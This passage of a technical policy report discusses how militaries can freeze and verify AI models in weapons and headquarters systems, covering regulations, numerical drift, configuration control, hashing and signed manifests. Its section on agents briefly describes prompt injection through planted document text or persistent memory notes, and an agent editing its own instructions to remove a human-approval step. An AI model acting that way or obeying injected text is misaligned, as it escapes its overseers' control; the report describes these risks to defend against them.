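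Neither text deals directly with systems that change their own code. The closest rule is a Pentagon software instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical or security-critical functions, and that teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used. The instruction is about developers who write software with AI tools. It's uncertain whether it also applies to a fielded system that rewrites a tool during a mission, but it would be odd for the Pentagon to require human review of such changes only during development.

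### The British conditions

JSP 936 mentions online learning by name. It says that where a system's requirements include changing the AI in place, the project's plans should cover how it will control the changes and maintain confidence in the system. The Ministry of Defence uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended good practice, so this planning is recommended but not compulsory.

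A drone that learns from every correction would be subject to compulsory rules. One requires testing of old and new behaviour after an update, such as exposure to new training data. A project that intends to modify the AI must also have procedures for continuing to assure that its behaviour is acceptable. Before a model is reused, including a retrained one, the risk owner must be satisfied that they have enough information about its assumptions, known errors and weaknesses. These rules fit retraining well. Applied literally to such a drone, they would require a regression test after every correction, which the drone would have to run itself or wait for someone else to run.

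The Ministry of Defence even allows for collaborative training, in which a team's human members and its AI adapt to each other, but it requires assurance of each team's overall behaviour, case by case. If 40 crews each train with their own drone, the force must assess 40 combinations, because one crew's good results are weak evidence of how another will perform.

JSP 936 lists adaptive behaviour, imprecise requirements and excessive complexity among the features that can make AI hard to assure. It states that in some applications these problems present too much risk and the project must not adopt AI. The ban depends on the application and would also apply to a frozen model that nobody could assure.

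The ministry acknowledges in a cover note that not everyone can comply yet. It describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools and frameworks are still in development, and tells organisations that fall short to understand the risk and plan how to comply. The November 2024 version commits the ministry to a review at least every two years, so one was due by about November 2026.

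### Fixed models in aviation

In October 2025, the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates the safety of British military flying, recommended that early uses of machine learning in aircraft systems produce models that "then remain fixed" for integration and for use within a defined operational design domain. It warned that adaptive systems performing safety-related functions would bring "significant certification challenges" until engineers better understand how to assure them.

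The notice is guidance, and it covers only AI that influences an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features. It would probably cover the drone's vehicle-recognition model if the aircraft steered itself towards whatever the model recognised, but not if the model only sent reports to an operator. For smaller drones that need no formal certificate, the Military Aviation Authority says that adaptive safety functions would probably leave a gap in assurance. It suggests ways to manage the gap, such as manual overrides, kill switches, restrictions on operations and a "safety net" of conventional software around the AI. An operator could therefore propose a learning system and argue that the safety net contains it.

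Civil aviation takes a similar approach, and the British notice refers military applicants to civil guidance. A concept paper on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers models trained before approval and then frozen, and leaves online learning for later work. No rule bans models that learn in flight, but they are hard to certify because the applicant has to prove safety and the regulator hasn't said what proof it would accept.

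EUROCAE, a European body for aviation equipment standards, and SAE, its American counterpart, are writing a joint process standard for safety-related aviation products that use AI. It also starts with models whose training is complete before they enter service. In October 2025, the Military Aviation Authority described the standard as still in development, so a certification team should check its status before planning around it.

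Armed forces can't just copy the civil approach. An airliner's surroundings change slowly, and nobody is trying to deceive its cameras. An armed force faces an enemy who studies its systems, and delays in changing them can lead to deaths. But the enemy can also supply the examples a military system learns from, which is a reason for more caution about in-service learning than an airline would need. The civil preference for fixed models therefore suits armed forces better than the civil pace of replacing them.

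### Legal review of a weapon that has learned

Article 36 requires states to review new weapons when they study, develop, acquire or adopt them. It doesn't mention learning or specify when a modified weapon becomes a new one.

In its 2006 guide to legal reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) treats an existing weapon as subject to review when a modification alters its function. A drone retrained to attack people as well as vehicles would clearly need a review. It is less clear whether a drone would need one if it still attacks tanks but makes different mistakes after retraining.

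A practical test is whether new weights change the facts the lawyer relied on. The law requires an attacker to distinguish between military targets and civilians, so a review of the armed drone might rest on three findings: it attacks only armoured vehicles, it seldom mistakes a tractor for a tank, and crews will use it away from towns. If all three still hold with the new weights, the lawyer has nothing new to decide, but if any of them no longer holds, the earlier conclusion loses its basis, however small the change to the file.

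Engineers have to test those findings separately, because an overall comparison can hide a large change in one of them. Suppose the old and new versions give different outputs for 0.5% of the vehicles in a set of recorded images, and tractors make up 1% of all the vehicles in the set. If all the differences fall on tractors, the new version treats half of them differently. That could undermine the legal review even though the overall difference is small. The comparison needs enough images of tractors, ambulances and buses to put a bound on the rate of differing outputs for each.

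A lawyer can review a retrained version of a drone before anyone uses it, but if the drone learns during a mission, the change takes effect before a lawyer could hear of it. The state would therefore have to review the learning process in advance, set limits within which the legal findings hold, and prevent the drone from learning behavior outside them. If the state can't show that the drone will stay within those limits, it is hard to see how a lawyer could reach a conclusion about the weapon as crews will use it.

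The United States hasn't joined the Protocol, but it conducts legal reviews under its own directives. Directive 3000.09 requires them for the "intended acquisition, procurement, or modification" of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Unlike Article 36, it explicitly covers modifications. But the word "intended" fits learned changes poorly, because nobody intends a particular learned change in the way that a programme intends an upgrade. Lawyers can best address this in the review before fielding, by asking whether the weapon will learn and within what limits. The counter-drone memorandum sets a general target of 10 days for legal reviews once lawyers have the necessary information. That may be enough for a frozen version with good test records, but it is very little time to judge every version that a learning process might produce.

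### The Political Declaration and monitoring

The Political Declaration addresses learning more directly than any other international text. It says that for self-learning or continuously updating military AI, states should ensure, "through processes such as monitoring", that critical safety features have not been degraded. The wording on safety features closely follows Directive 3000.09, but the directive requires testing after a change, while the Declaration gives monitoring as an example of a sufficient process. This is a weaker condition because monitoring can only find a fault once a crew is using the bad version, whereas testing can stop that version before it is used.

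Suppose the drone misses 1% of vehicles when assessed, and learning raises this to 5%. Analysts check 100 vehicles that they have identified by other means, and raise an alarm if the drone missed three or more. They will detect the change about 88% of the time, and if the miss rate were still 1%, they would raise a false alarm about 8% of the time. This test is fairly reliable, but by the time it is done, the changed drone has missed about five vehicles on average. The analysts also need an independent way to find the missed vehicles, which they often won't have in wartime, because an operator sees every false report but very few of the misses.

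### Proposals to ban weapons that evolve

Some states and organisations have proposed bans that would reach certain forms of learning. They differ a good deal in what they would prohibit.

In papers for the United Nations talks on conventional weapons in 2018 and 2022, China listed the characteristics that together make an autonomous weapon unacceptable. One is evolution, meaning that the device learns by interacting with its environment and expands its functions and capabilities beyond human expectations. To be unacceptable, the weapon must also be lethal, indiscriminate, free of human intervention throughout its task and impossible to stop once started, so a learning drone with a working off switch would not qualify. Hardly any military would want a weapon with all these characteristics, so the proposal would restrict its supporters very little.

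In 2021, the French defence ministry's ethics committee described a fully autonomous lethal weapon as one that can change its own operating rules, particularly for attacking targets, beyond a set framework of use, and can decide to act without any assessment by military command. It advised France to renounce such weapons. The reference to a framework leaves room for learning within limits that commanders have set. For example, a drone could stay within the framework if it adjusted its camera settings to snow, but not if it added a new class of target.

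The ICRC judges a weapon by how well people can predict it, not by whether it learns. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the ICRC has called for a binding instrument that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict the rest. The ICRC's 2021 position described unpredictable weapons as those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Learning in service makes a weapon harder to predict, so the ban would probably cover many weapons that learn. It could also cover a frozen weapon whose model behaved erratically. The ICRC's test is a better test of danger than the Chinese one, but it is harder to apply because states would have to agree on how much predictability is sufficient.

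None of these proposals has become law. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapons, held their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. They agreed to a two-year process in which a group of government experts will develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend its legal form. A binding protocol remains possible, but the conference gave no mandate to negotiate one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to a resolution from the month before in which 163 states had called for negotiations.

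Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, drawing on Reuters, reported that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a measure. This process is therefore unlikely to produce a treaty rule on learning weapons before 2028, and may not produce one then. Until it does, whether a force's weapons may learn depends on its own national rules and the general law of war.

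### The objection that retesting shuts out learning

Jason Nunes, a US Army captain, argues that the American rules already go too far. In *DOD Policy Ignores Machine Learning*, published by the military communications association AFCEA, he writes that Directive 3000.09 requires extensive testing after any software change. Machine learning improves software through many small changes, so he thinks the requirement cancels that advantage. He wants the Pentagon to remove the requirement to free programmers for other work and to keep up with China. He argues that a split second in a defence system's reaction could decide the outcome in combat.

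Nunes is right that a weapon can't learn freely during a mission and also undergo a proper test after every step. A force that accepts the testing rule gives up some speed. But he overstates the rule. The directive calls for appropriate tests, automated where feasible. If a computer runs the drone's model on 30 images a second, it can compare the old and new versions on 3,000 recorded images in under four minutes. Flight trials, safety evaluations and legal reviews take far longer, but a small change may not need all of them. Under the rule, a force can also retrain its models as often as it can assess the results.

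He answers the fear of unexpected behaviour by saying that a human must order any use of physical force, but the directive contains no such requirement. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and sets out how officials can approve weapons that engage targets without further input from an operator. Even when a person gives the order, they may be relying on the model's identification of an object as a tank. A learning step that makes this identification less reliable also weakens the human check.

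Nunes also assumes that the small changes are improvements. The experiments on fine-tuning, forgetting and updated classifiers showed that a change can help on average and still do harm in particular cases, and a force can find out whether a given change does such harm only by testing it. A reader who had worked at the US Air Force's operational test centre replied by citing the Mark 14 torpedo of the Second World War, whose repeated failures let many Japanese ships survive, and Boeing's 737 Max. Both cases show the harm that can result when equipment is tested too little and its faults are discovered in use. Neither involved a system that learned in service, so they don't show how much testing a small learned change needs.

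## Deciding what must stay fixed besides the weights

Two drones can carry identical weights and still report different vehicles, because a model's output also depends on the software, hardware and settings around it. The formula y = f(x; w) leaves these out. A fuller version is

y = F(x; w, c, m)

where c is the configuration (number format, software, processor, thresholds, prompts and so on) and m is whatever the system has stored from earlier use. Freezing w does nothing to hold c or m still.

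A force can freeze, bound or only log each item in c and m. Any change to a frozen item requires re-assessment, while a bounded item can vary within limits that the tests covered. If an item is only logged, investigators can use the record to reconstruct what happened. Freezing suits items that affect every output and have no reason to change in service, such as the number format, while logging suits items that are supposed to change, such as the day's incoming reports.

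### Number formats and compression

Developers often quantise a finished model, which means rounding its weights to a coarser number format so that it needs less memory and runs faster. In a 32-bit format, the drone's 50 million weights fill a 200-megabyte file. Rounding to 16 bits gives the 100-megabyte file described earlier. If the developers round to 8 bits to save power on the aircraft, the file shrinks to 50 megabytes and nearly every weight differs slightly from its trained value. The converted file is a different model, so it is the one to assess. The Department of Defense tells its testers to consider the effects of compression or conversion when a model moves between platforms.

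Rounding can change which objects the two-weight toy model reports. If the new format allows only multiples of 0.25, the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 both become 0.5. The parked truck with a cold engine then scores 0.5 instead of 0.6, and the model misses it because a score must be above the reporting threshold of 0.5. An 8-bit format is much finer. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, it would move each by at most about 0.004, so only objects that already scored within about 0.008 of the threshold could cross it.

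The effect in real models at 8 bits is similarly small but easy to measure. *Chinese Decision* (2026), a technical report on models that pick one answer from a fixed list, compares 8-bit and 16-bit versions of three models on 307,900 decisions. Average accuracy moved by at most 0.018 percentage points, but this hid changes in individual answers. In the largest model, 948 right answers became wrong and 1,002 wrong ones became right, and across the three models about 1% of all top answers changed.

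Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, work out how much an unchanged average can hide. If both versions get a share α of the answers right, the share s that both get right can lie anywhere in the range

max(0, 2α − 1) ≤ s ≤ α

Two versions that are each 60% accurate may therefore both be right on as few as 20% of the questions. This overlap can vary less as accuracy rises. If the drone model finds 99% of vehicles both before and after conversion, the converted version can newly miss at most 1% of them, though these could all be vehicles of one type.

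More aggressive compression does more damage, though ordinary checks may not detect it. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested five language models at several precisions and found that accuracy fell by at most 3.1 points. The confidence intervals at different precisions all overlapped, so a standard evaluation would have flagged none of the models, but the paper warns that this doesn't show they are safe. At the extreme, *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Almeida Felicio, 2026) found that rounding weights to 2 bits changed 94% to 100% of the models' choices of next token (a word or part of a word).

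Her study covered 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models, and it offers a way to read a supplier's compression report. Let p be the original model's probabilities for the possible next tokens and q the altered copy's. Their total variation is

TV = ½ Σ |p − q|

summed over the tokens and then averaged over positions in the text. The share of changed choices was close to this number, with a median ratio of 1.05, so an average total variation of 0.03 means that roughly 3% of choices change. Many reports instead give the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. When Almeida Felicio compared pairs of compressed models reported on different models and texts, this divergence ranked the wrong one as closer to its original in 11% of cases, against 1% for total variation. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) checked the total-variation rule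 on small decision models. It held for rounded weights, with a median ratio of 0.92, but worked poorly when engineers deleted parts of the model. A force that has both versions doesn't need the rule, because it can run them on its own images and count the differences.

It also helps to know which images to look at. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) studied reward models, which score other models' answers, and treated rounding as random noise added to the margin, the distance between a score and the point where the decision changes. For a margin m and noise of typical size σ,

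P(decision changes) = Φ(−|m|/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If rounding shifts the drone's confidence scores by about 0.01, an object 0.01 above the threshold has a 16% chance of dropping out, while one 0.03 above it has a chance of about 0.1%. Across 30 combinations of model and rounding method, between 88.9% and 100% of changed decisions had margins below 2σ. Earlier work summarised in *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) points the same way: 4-bit rounding cost language models most confidence on questions where they were already unsure.

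Nobody has shown that vehicle detectors follow the same curve, but the idea is a reasonable guide to choosing test images. It also suggests why a small average change may matter more to an army than to a business, since vehicles under camouflage nets or at the edge of the camera's range tend to score near the threshold, and those are the vehicles an enemy has tried to hide. A force should freeze the number format, treat every conversion as a new model, and log the conversion tool and any sample images used to set the rounding, because converting again with other samples may produce different numbers.

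### Inference software and processors

A compiler turns the network into instructions for a particular processor, and inference software runs them. Either can change the order in which the processor adds numbers. In exact arithmetic the order makes no difference, but computers round after each step. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is rounded away, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A neural network adds millions of numbers for each output, so a new compiler version can shift its scores slightly even if the weights stay the same.

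*Chinese Decision* measured the effects of inference software and numerical precision separately in a small control test of 1,200 decisions. For the largest model, changing only the software altered 10 answers, and changing only the precision from 16 to 8 bits also altered 10. The developers had fine-tuned each model with an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and then merged it into the main file. Like changing the software, merging should make no mathematical difference, but it changed between 0.45% and 0.68% of top answers. A headquarters that tests its fine-tuned language model with a separate adapter and then deploys a merged file has therefore tested a slightly different model from the one it deploys. The paper advises users whose applications rely on thresholds to validate the exact file they deploy.

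Processors can have larger effects on language models, because one changed token alters everything written after it. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of graphics processor, two or four processors at a time, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 questions. The models always took the most probable next token. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, accuracy on 30 competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation across the set-ups of 9.15 percentage points in a common 16-bit format and zero in 32-bit arithmetic. On a larger set of 500 problems, the 16-bit figure was only 1.04 points, so much of the 9.15-point variation comes from the small size of the first test. The individual answers still varied considerably, and their lengths could differ by thousands of tokens.

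One pair of answers diverged at a token where one set-up gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Near-ties like the second are common in 16-bit formats, where Almeida Felicio found that the two most likely tokens were exactly tied at a median of 1.16% of steps.

Even one server with fixed hardware can give different answers to the same question. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes giving Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with its temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at zero. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at token 103, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and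 8 gave it as "New York City".

Yuan and colleagues attribute such differences to the order in which a processor's parallel threads do their additions. Thinking Machines Lab shows that this explanation is incomplete, since repeating the same multiplication on the same processor gives identical bits. The lab traces the variation to batching. A server groups requests that arrive together, and the group's size affects the order of additions. A staff officer's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. If this is right, the drone's outputs should be much more repeatable than the language model's, because the drone processes one frame at a time on one type of chip. Testers can check this by running the same recorded frames twice and comparing every output.

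Engineers can also remove the effect of batch size with routines that always add numbers in the same order. With these, all 1,000 texts were identical, but a separate speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of about 34% for a different serving program. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against forcing language models to be deterministic. Repeatable outputs make an investigation easier but don't make the answers correct, and a tester who sees one fixed answer may miss a worse one that a slightly different question would produce.

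For both the drone and the language model, a force should freeze the compiler, the inference software, the driver and the type of processor. For the language model, it should also either accept slower, fixed-order routines or run the tests at the batch sizes the server will handle in service and log the batch size for each request.

### Cameras and preprocessing

Before the drone's model receives a frame, other software crops it, resizes it and rescales its brightness. If the model was trained on brightness values from 0 to 1 and an update sends it values from 0 to 255, it will fail so badly that the crew notices at once. A new resizing routine that slightly blurs edges is harder to spot, because it may make the model miss only the most distant vehicles. Engineers can detect both faults by storing a few hundred raw frames along with the model's reports on them, running the frames through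 the whole chain again after any software change, and comparing the new reports with the stored ones.

Replaying old frames won't reveal a change in the camera. If a repair unit fits a lens with twice the field of view, a truck seen from 1,500 metres covers as few pixels as it did from 3,000 metres with the old lens. The drone is still within its approved heights, but nobody has tested its model on such images. A crew could catch this before take-off by pointing the camera at a panel of known size. The force should freeze the type of camera and lens along with the preprocessing code, and set bounds on focus and calibration error. Exposure changes with the light, so the drone should log it for each frame.

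### Decision thresholds

A threshold is a single number outside the weights, and it can change a system's behaviour more than 8-bit rounding does. The models in *Chinese Decision* can also pick out names and other items in a text. On 31 October 2026 the developers added a lower threshold for this task to the released settings, without changing the weights. With the lower threshold, the 4-billion-weight model found 68.7% of the real items, up from 61.1%, but only 72.5% of the items it reported were correct, down from 78.9%.

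If a vehicle detector had those figures and 1,000 vehicles lay in its path, it would find 687 instead of 611, but its false reports would rise from about 163 to about 261. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the unit does with a report. A reconnaissance team may accept more false reports to find more vehicles, whereas a unit that fires on the reports may not, so operators have good reasons to want more than one threshold. The force can allow this by assessing a short list of thresholds, restricting operators to that list, and logging each change.

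### Sampling settings, prompts and filters

The temperature T sets how much chance enters a language model's choice of each token. If z is the model's raw score for a token, the probability of that token is

p = exp(z/T) / Σ exp(z/T)

with the sum taken over all tokens. Take two tokens with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the first has a probability of 73%, and at 0.5 it has 88%. Raising the temperature makes unlikely wording more frequent, including unlikely mistakes. The force should freeze it, together with the limit on answer length, since a shorter limit can cut off a summary before its last warning. The random seed, the number that starts the random choices, can vary if the server logs it. LMSYS lets users set a seed for each request, which makes a randomly chosen answer repeatable when the other settings are deterministic.

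A system prompt is text that the service places before every user's question. It is technically part of the input x, but it acts like part of the system because it is the same in every request. Suppose the headquarters prompt tells the model to point out where reports disagree, and an administrator deletes that line to save space. The summaries become shorter and smoother, and staff may well prefer them. Only a test with deliberately conflicting reports would reveal the loss. A force should freeze the system prompt word for word and log the users' questions.

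Filters are separate programs that block or rewrite what goes into the model or comes out of it. Many contain their own models, whose weights and thresholds need the same treatment as the main model's weights. A changed filter usually shows up as a jump or fall in the share of blocked requests. Staff may need to add a new codename to a list of blocked terms without waiting for a full re-assessment, so the force could let a named officer add terms but not remove them.

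### Retrieval databases and tools

Retrieval software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input. This lets the headquarters model answer questions about this morning's reports although its training ended months ago. The collection must keep changing to serve this purpose, but the force can freeze the search method, including the number of passages it returns, and limit which sources may add documents. It should also log the passages retrieved for each answer, so that an investigator can tell whether the model misread a report or the search failed to find it.

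Limiting the model's sources is also a security measure. A captured or intercepted document may contain a sentence written to look like an instruction, and the model may follow it. The US defence authorisation act for 2026 requires a Pentagon policy on AI security to address this threat, called prompt injection, among others.

Tools are programs that the model can call, such as a calculator or a map service. When a tool changes, the model's answers can become wrong even though the model has not changed. If a map service switches to nautical miles and the model reads them as kilometres, it will report a target 18.5 kilometres away as 10. Running a few fixed queries with known answers every day would reveal this. The force should freeze the list of tools and what each may do, and log every call. Adding a tool that sends messages or changes files calls for re-assessment even if the model's text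 stays the same, because a mistake in the text can then become an action.

### How a system with frozen weights can modify itself

An agent is a language model that works in a loop: software carries out the actions that the model writes, returns the results, and asks it for the next step. If the software also keeps notes from one task to the next, the stored state changes with use:

m(t+1) = G(m(t), x(t), y(t))

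Here G is the rule for updating the notes. The formula has the same form as the one for in-service learning, except that m changes and w stays fixed.

Suppose a staff officer tells the headquarters agent that one unit's bridge reports are out of date. The agent saves a note to ignore that unit's reports. A week later the unit reports that a bridge has collapsed, and the agent leaves this out of its summary. A check of the weights would find no change, but the system now behaves in a way that nobody tested. An attacker can do the same damage on purpose through prompt injection. If a sentence planted in a document gets the agent to save a note, the note continues to affect the agent's answers after someone has deleted the document.

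Notes are only one way an agent's behavior can change while its weights stay fixed. An agent with permission to edit its own instructions could remove the line that requires a person to approve its plans. An agent that can save code might write a faulty program for converting map coordinates and reuse it for months. Retrieval can also change behavior, though less obviously. When an agent files its summaries in the same collection it later searches, the collection becomes a memory, and the agent can retrieve its own early mistake as a source.

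The drone's behavior can also change without a learning rule. Some networks keep running averages of the data they have processed and use them to rescale later inputs. If an engineer leaves the software in training mode, these averages keep updating in flight, even though the file on the drone's disk stays the same. A routine that raises the reporting threshold after several false alarms also changes the drone's behavior without changing that file.

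A freeze must therefore forbid the system to:

- train, load an adapter or switch to another model
- write to its own prompts, settings, filters, tool list or permissions
- carry notes or conversation history from one task into the next
- keep code that it wrote during a task after the task ends
- search its own earlier outputs unless a person has approved them
- make any of these changes through another agent or a user's account

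The computer's access controls have to enforce these limits on what the agent can change, because the agent could edit or ignore a line in the prompt that tells it not to edit its instructions. The agent can keep working notes during a single task if the software resets it to the assessed starting state afterwards. Resetting makes the agent less useful to staff who want it to remember their preferences, and some designs add memory to a frozen model for that reason.

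### What a bill of materials leaves out

Some of this information may come with the model. A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a program, and a statement accompanying the same US act asks the Pentagon to apply its policies on such lists to AI "where feasible". Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, proposes a standard version for military AI. The author, a US Navy engineering officer, wants each model to carry seven records when it moves between services:

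- a description of the model, its origin and its performance
- a description of the training and test data
- the history of how developers trained it
- any models or weights taken from elsewhere
- the software libraries it needs
- the results of security tests
- the government's legal rights to each part

This would be a large improvement on a file with a name and a date, but it describes how developers built the model more fully than how a unit runs it. The list has no entry for prompts, thresholds, sampling settings, retrieval data, memory, tools or the processor in service. The gap matters most for language models. Courtney puts document summarisation in the lowest of three risk tiers, where automated checks would certify a model within 72 hours. Such checks could approve a headquarters model whose prompt and tools appear nowhere in its records. A force could use the bill as part of its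 record of the assessed configuration and add the missing items itself.

### Two example configurations

The values in both tables are invented. The weight files, software and settings would each also need a hash and a signature, so a unit can check them.

For the drone:

| Item | Assessed value | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 8-bit file of 50 MB, converted from a 32-bit file of 200 MB | Freeze |
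| Conversion | Tool version and 500 sample images | Log |
| Compiler, inference software and driver | One named version of each; inference mode; one frame at a time | Freeze |
| Processor | One type of chip | Freeze |
| Camera and lens | One type of each; passes the panel check before take-off | Freeze the types, bound the calibration |
| Preprocessing | Resize to 640 × 640 pixels; brightness from 0 to 1 | Freeze |
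| Reporting threshold | 0.5 or 0.6 | Bound to these two values |
| Conditions of use | Daylight, temperate farmland, 300 to 1,500 metres | Bound |
| Stored state | Vehicle tracks, erased after landing | Bound |
| Flight record | Frames, exposure, height, threshold and reports | Log |

For the headquarters language model:

| Item | Assessed value | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 16-bit files with the adapter already merged | Freeze |
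| Serving software and processors | One version; four processors of one type | Freeze |
| Batch size | 1 to 32 requests | Bound and log |
| Sampling | Temperature 0.2; at most 2,000 tokens per answer | Freeze, but log the seed |
| System prompt | Full text of version 14 | Freeze |
| Filters | Models, thresholds and rules | Freeze, except for additions to the blocked terms |
| Search method | One search model; eight passages per question | Freeze |
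| Documents | Three approved collections, without the model's own output | Bound the sources, log the passages |
| Memory | Empty at the start of each task; limited conversation length | Freeze the starting state, bound the length |
| Tools | Document search, calculator and map lookup, all read-only | Freeze the list and permissions, log the calls |

Every item allowed to vary within set limits adds to the testing. If the drone could use two thresholds, two types of processor and two cameras, there would be eight combinations, and testing each one 300 times would take 2,400 trials. Testers can rerun the same recorded frames for the thresholds and processors, which costs little, but a second camera needs new flights. A programme that wants to stock a spare type of camera has to pay for those flights before approval, or ground the drones that carry it until the flights are done.

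## Recording the assessed model and enforcing the match

Tables like the two above describe what testers assessed, but they don't stop anyone from loading a different file. To enforce the match, a force needs a way to recognise the assessed files exactly, and computers that check them before and during use. A sound procedure has nine steps:

1. Convert the model to the format in which it will run, and assess that file.
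2. Compute the file's hash.
3. List the hash in a manifest, together with the other fixed parts.
4. Have the approving authority sign the manifest, as well as the developer.
5. Store the model read-only, on a computer without training code.
6. Verify the signatures and hashes at every start-up.
7. Report the result by attestation.
8. Repeat the check during service.
9. Log every result.

Much of this follows *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency), the FBI and allied agencies. The guidance is for organisations that use their own computers to run AI built by someone else, so it fits the headquarters language model well, but the drone less so.

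### Hashing the assessed file

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, gives 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. In standard computer text, the words "hello" and "Hello" differ by one bit, but their SHA-256 values begin 2cf24dba and 185f8db3. Changing one weight in the drone's model changes the hash just as thoroughly. The chance that an accidental change leaves it the same is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶, or roughly 1 in 10⁷⁷, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same SHA-256 value on purpose. (Researchers have done this for pairs of files with two older functions, MD5 and SHA-1, so a force shouldn't use those.)

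A matching hash shows that two files are identical, but it is not evidence that the model works. A mismatch doesn't show how much has changed, because flipping one bit and replacing the entire model both produce a hash unrelated to the original.

Assessors should compute their own hash of the converted file before the tests begin, and again when the tests end, to confirm that they tested the same file throughout. A hash that arrives with a supplier's model shows only that the file did not change in transit. Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) guidance, issued with agencies from seven other countries, warns that a hash verifies data only against its source and does not detect changes made before publication.

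### Hash trees for large models

At 500 MB per second, hashing the drone's 50 MB file takes 0.1 seconds. Hashing a 1 TB language model takes about 33 minutes, which is a long wait every time a server restarts. Spoczynski and Melara (2025) estimate tens of minutes for a model near 1 TB on an ordinary processor in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*. Their estimate for a collection of 10,000 models implies speeds of 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second, so 6 to 12 minutes may be possible for a 1 TB model on better hardware.

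SHA-256 works through a file in order, and each step needs the result of the one before, so several processors can't share the work. A hash tree gets around this by cutting the file into pieces. With four pieces, w₁ to w₄, the computer first hashes each one:

h₁ = H(w₁), h₂ = H(w₂), h₃ = H(w₃), h₄ = H(w₄)

It then joins the results in pairs and hashes each pair, until one value is left:

a = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), b = H(h₃ ‖ h₄), root = H(a ‖ b)

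The sign ‖ means "followed by". If anyone alters w₃, h₃, b and the root all change, so the root identifies the whole file just as a single hash would. But the pieces can be hashed at the same time. If the 1 TB model is split into 1,000 pieces of 1 GB and the server uses 50 processor cores, each core hashes 20 pieces at two seconds each, and the job takes about 40 seconds. This assumes the storage can deliver 25 GB per second, which many servers can't manage.

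The tree also lets a computer check one piece without the others. To check w₃, the computer needs only w₃, h₄, a and the approved root. It computes h₃, then b, then the root, and compares the result with the approved root. For a model in 1,024 pieces, checking one piece requires ten stored hashes, or 320 bytes. If the root is wrong, the same method finds the damaged piece, and the unit can replace 1 GB instead of 1 TB. The record must also include the piece size, because cutting the same file differently gives a different root.

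### The manifest

A manifest lists every file in the assessed configuration with its hash. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard industry format for this. One signature covers the whole list, which can include weights, configuration files and tokenizers (which define how a language model splits text into tokens). The signature is in a separate file, so the headquarters can verify a supplier's model without altering it.

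A single manifest prevents an error that separate signatures would allow. Suppose an administrator combines the weights from version 14 with the filter rules from version 12. Each file has a valid signature, but nobody assessed the combination. A check against the version 14 manifest would show that the filter rules don't match.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends one hash for a small model, a hash for each file in a larger one, and hashes of portions of very large files. It also recommends a new signature whenever someone retrains, fine-tunes or quantises a model. Security patches to the software around the model also require a new signature, because the patched system no longer matches the old manifest. Under DoD (2025) guidance on AI cybersecurity, engineers should retest the model after administrators fix serious vulnerabilities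 in its supporting software or infrastructure. The authority then has to sign a new manifest.

Some of the fixed parts are not files. The manifest can list the drone's lens type, but a mechanic has to check that the right lens is on the aircraft.

### Signatures and keys

Anyone who can replace the model can also edit an unsigned manifest to match. A digital signature prevents this with a pair of keys. The signer keeps a private key secret and uses it to compute a signature s from the manifest M:

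s = Sign(private key, H(M))

Anyone with the matching public key can check that signature s matches manifest M, but can't use that key to produce a valid signature for a different manifest. A successful check shows that someone with access to the private key signed this exact manifest. It doesn't show that the signer tested anything, and the Coalition for Secure AI says that a signature does not guarantee a model's performance or robustness.

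The developer's signature confirms who published a model, but only the approving authority's signature confirms that the model has been assessed for its intended use. NVIDIA has signed every model published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to the Coalition for Secure AI. A headquarters that downloads one can confirm that NVIDIA published it, but NVIDIA has never assessed it for summarising intelligence reports. If the drone accepted any model with the developer's signature, the developer could put an unassessed update into service without the authority's approval. The drone should also require the authority's signature.

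In its statement, the authority should specify what it approves. Both the official who accepted the test results and the one who accepted the cybersecurity risk should sign the statement, because security accreditation is not evidence of accuracy.

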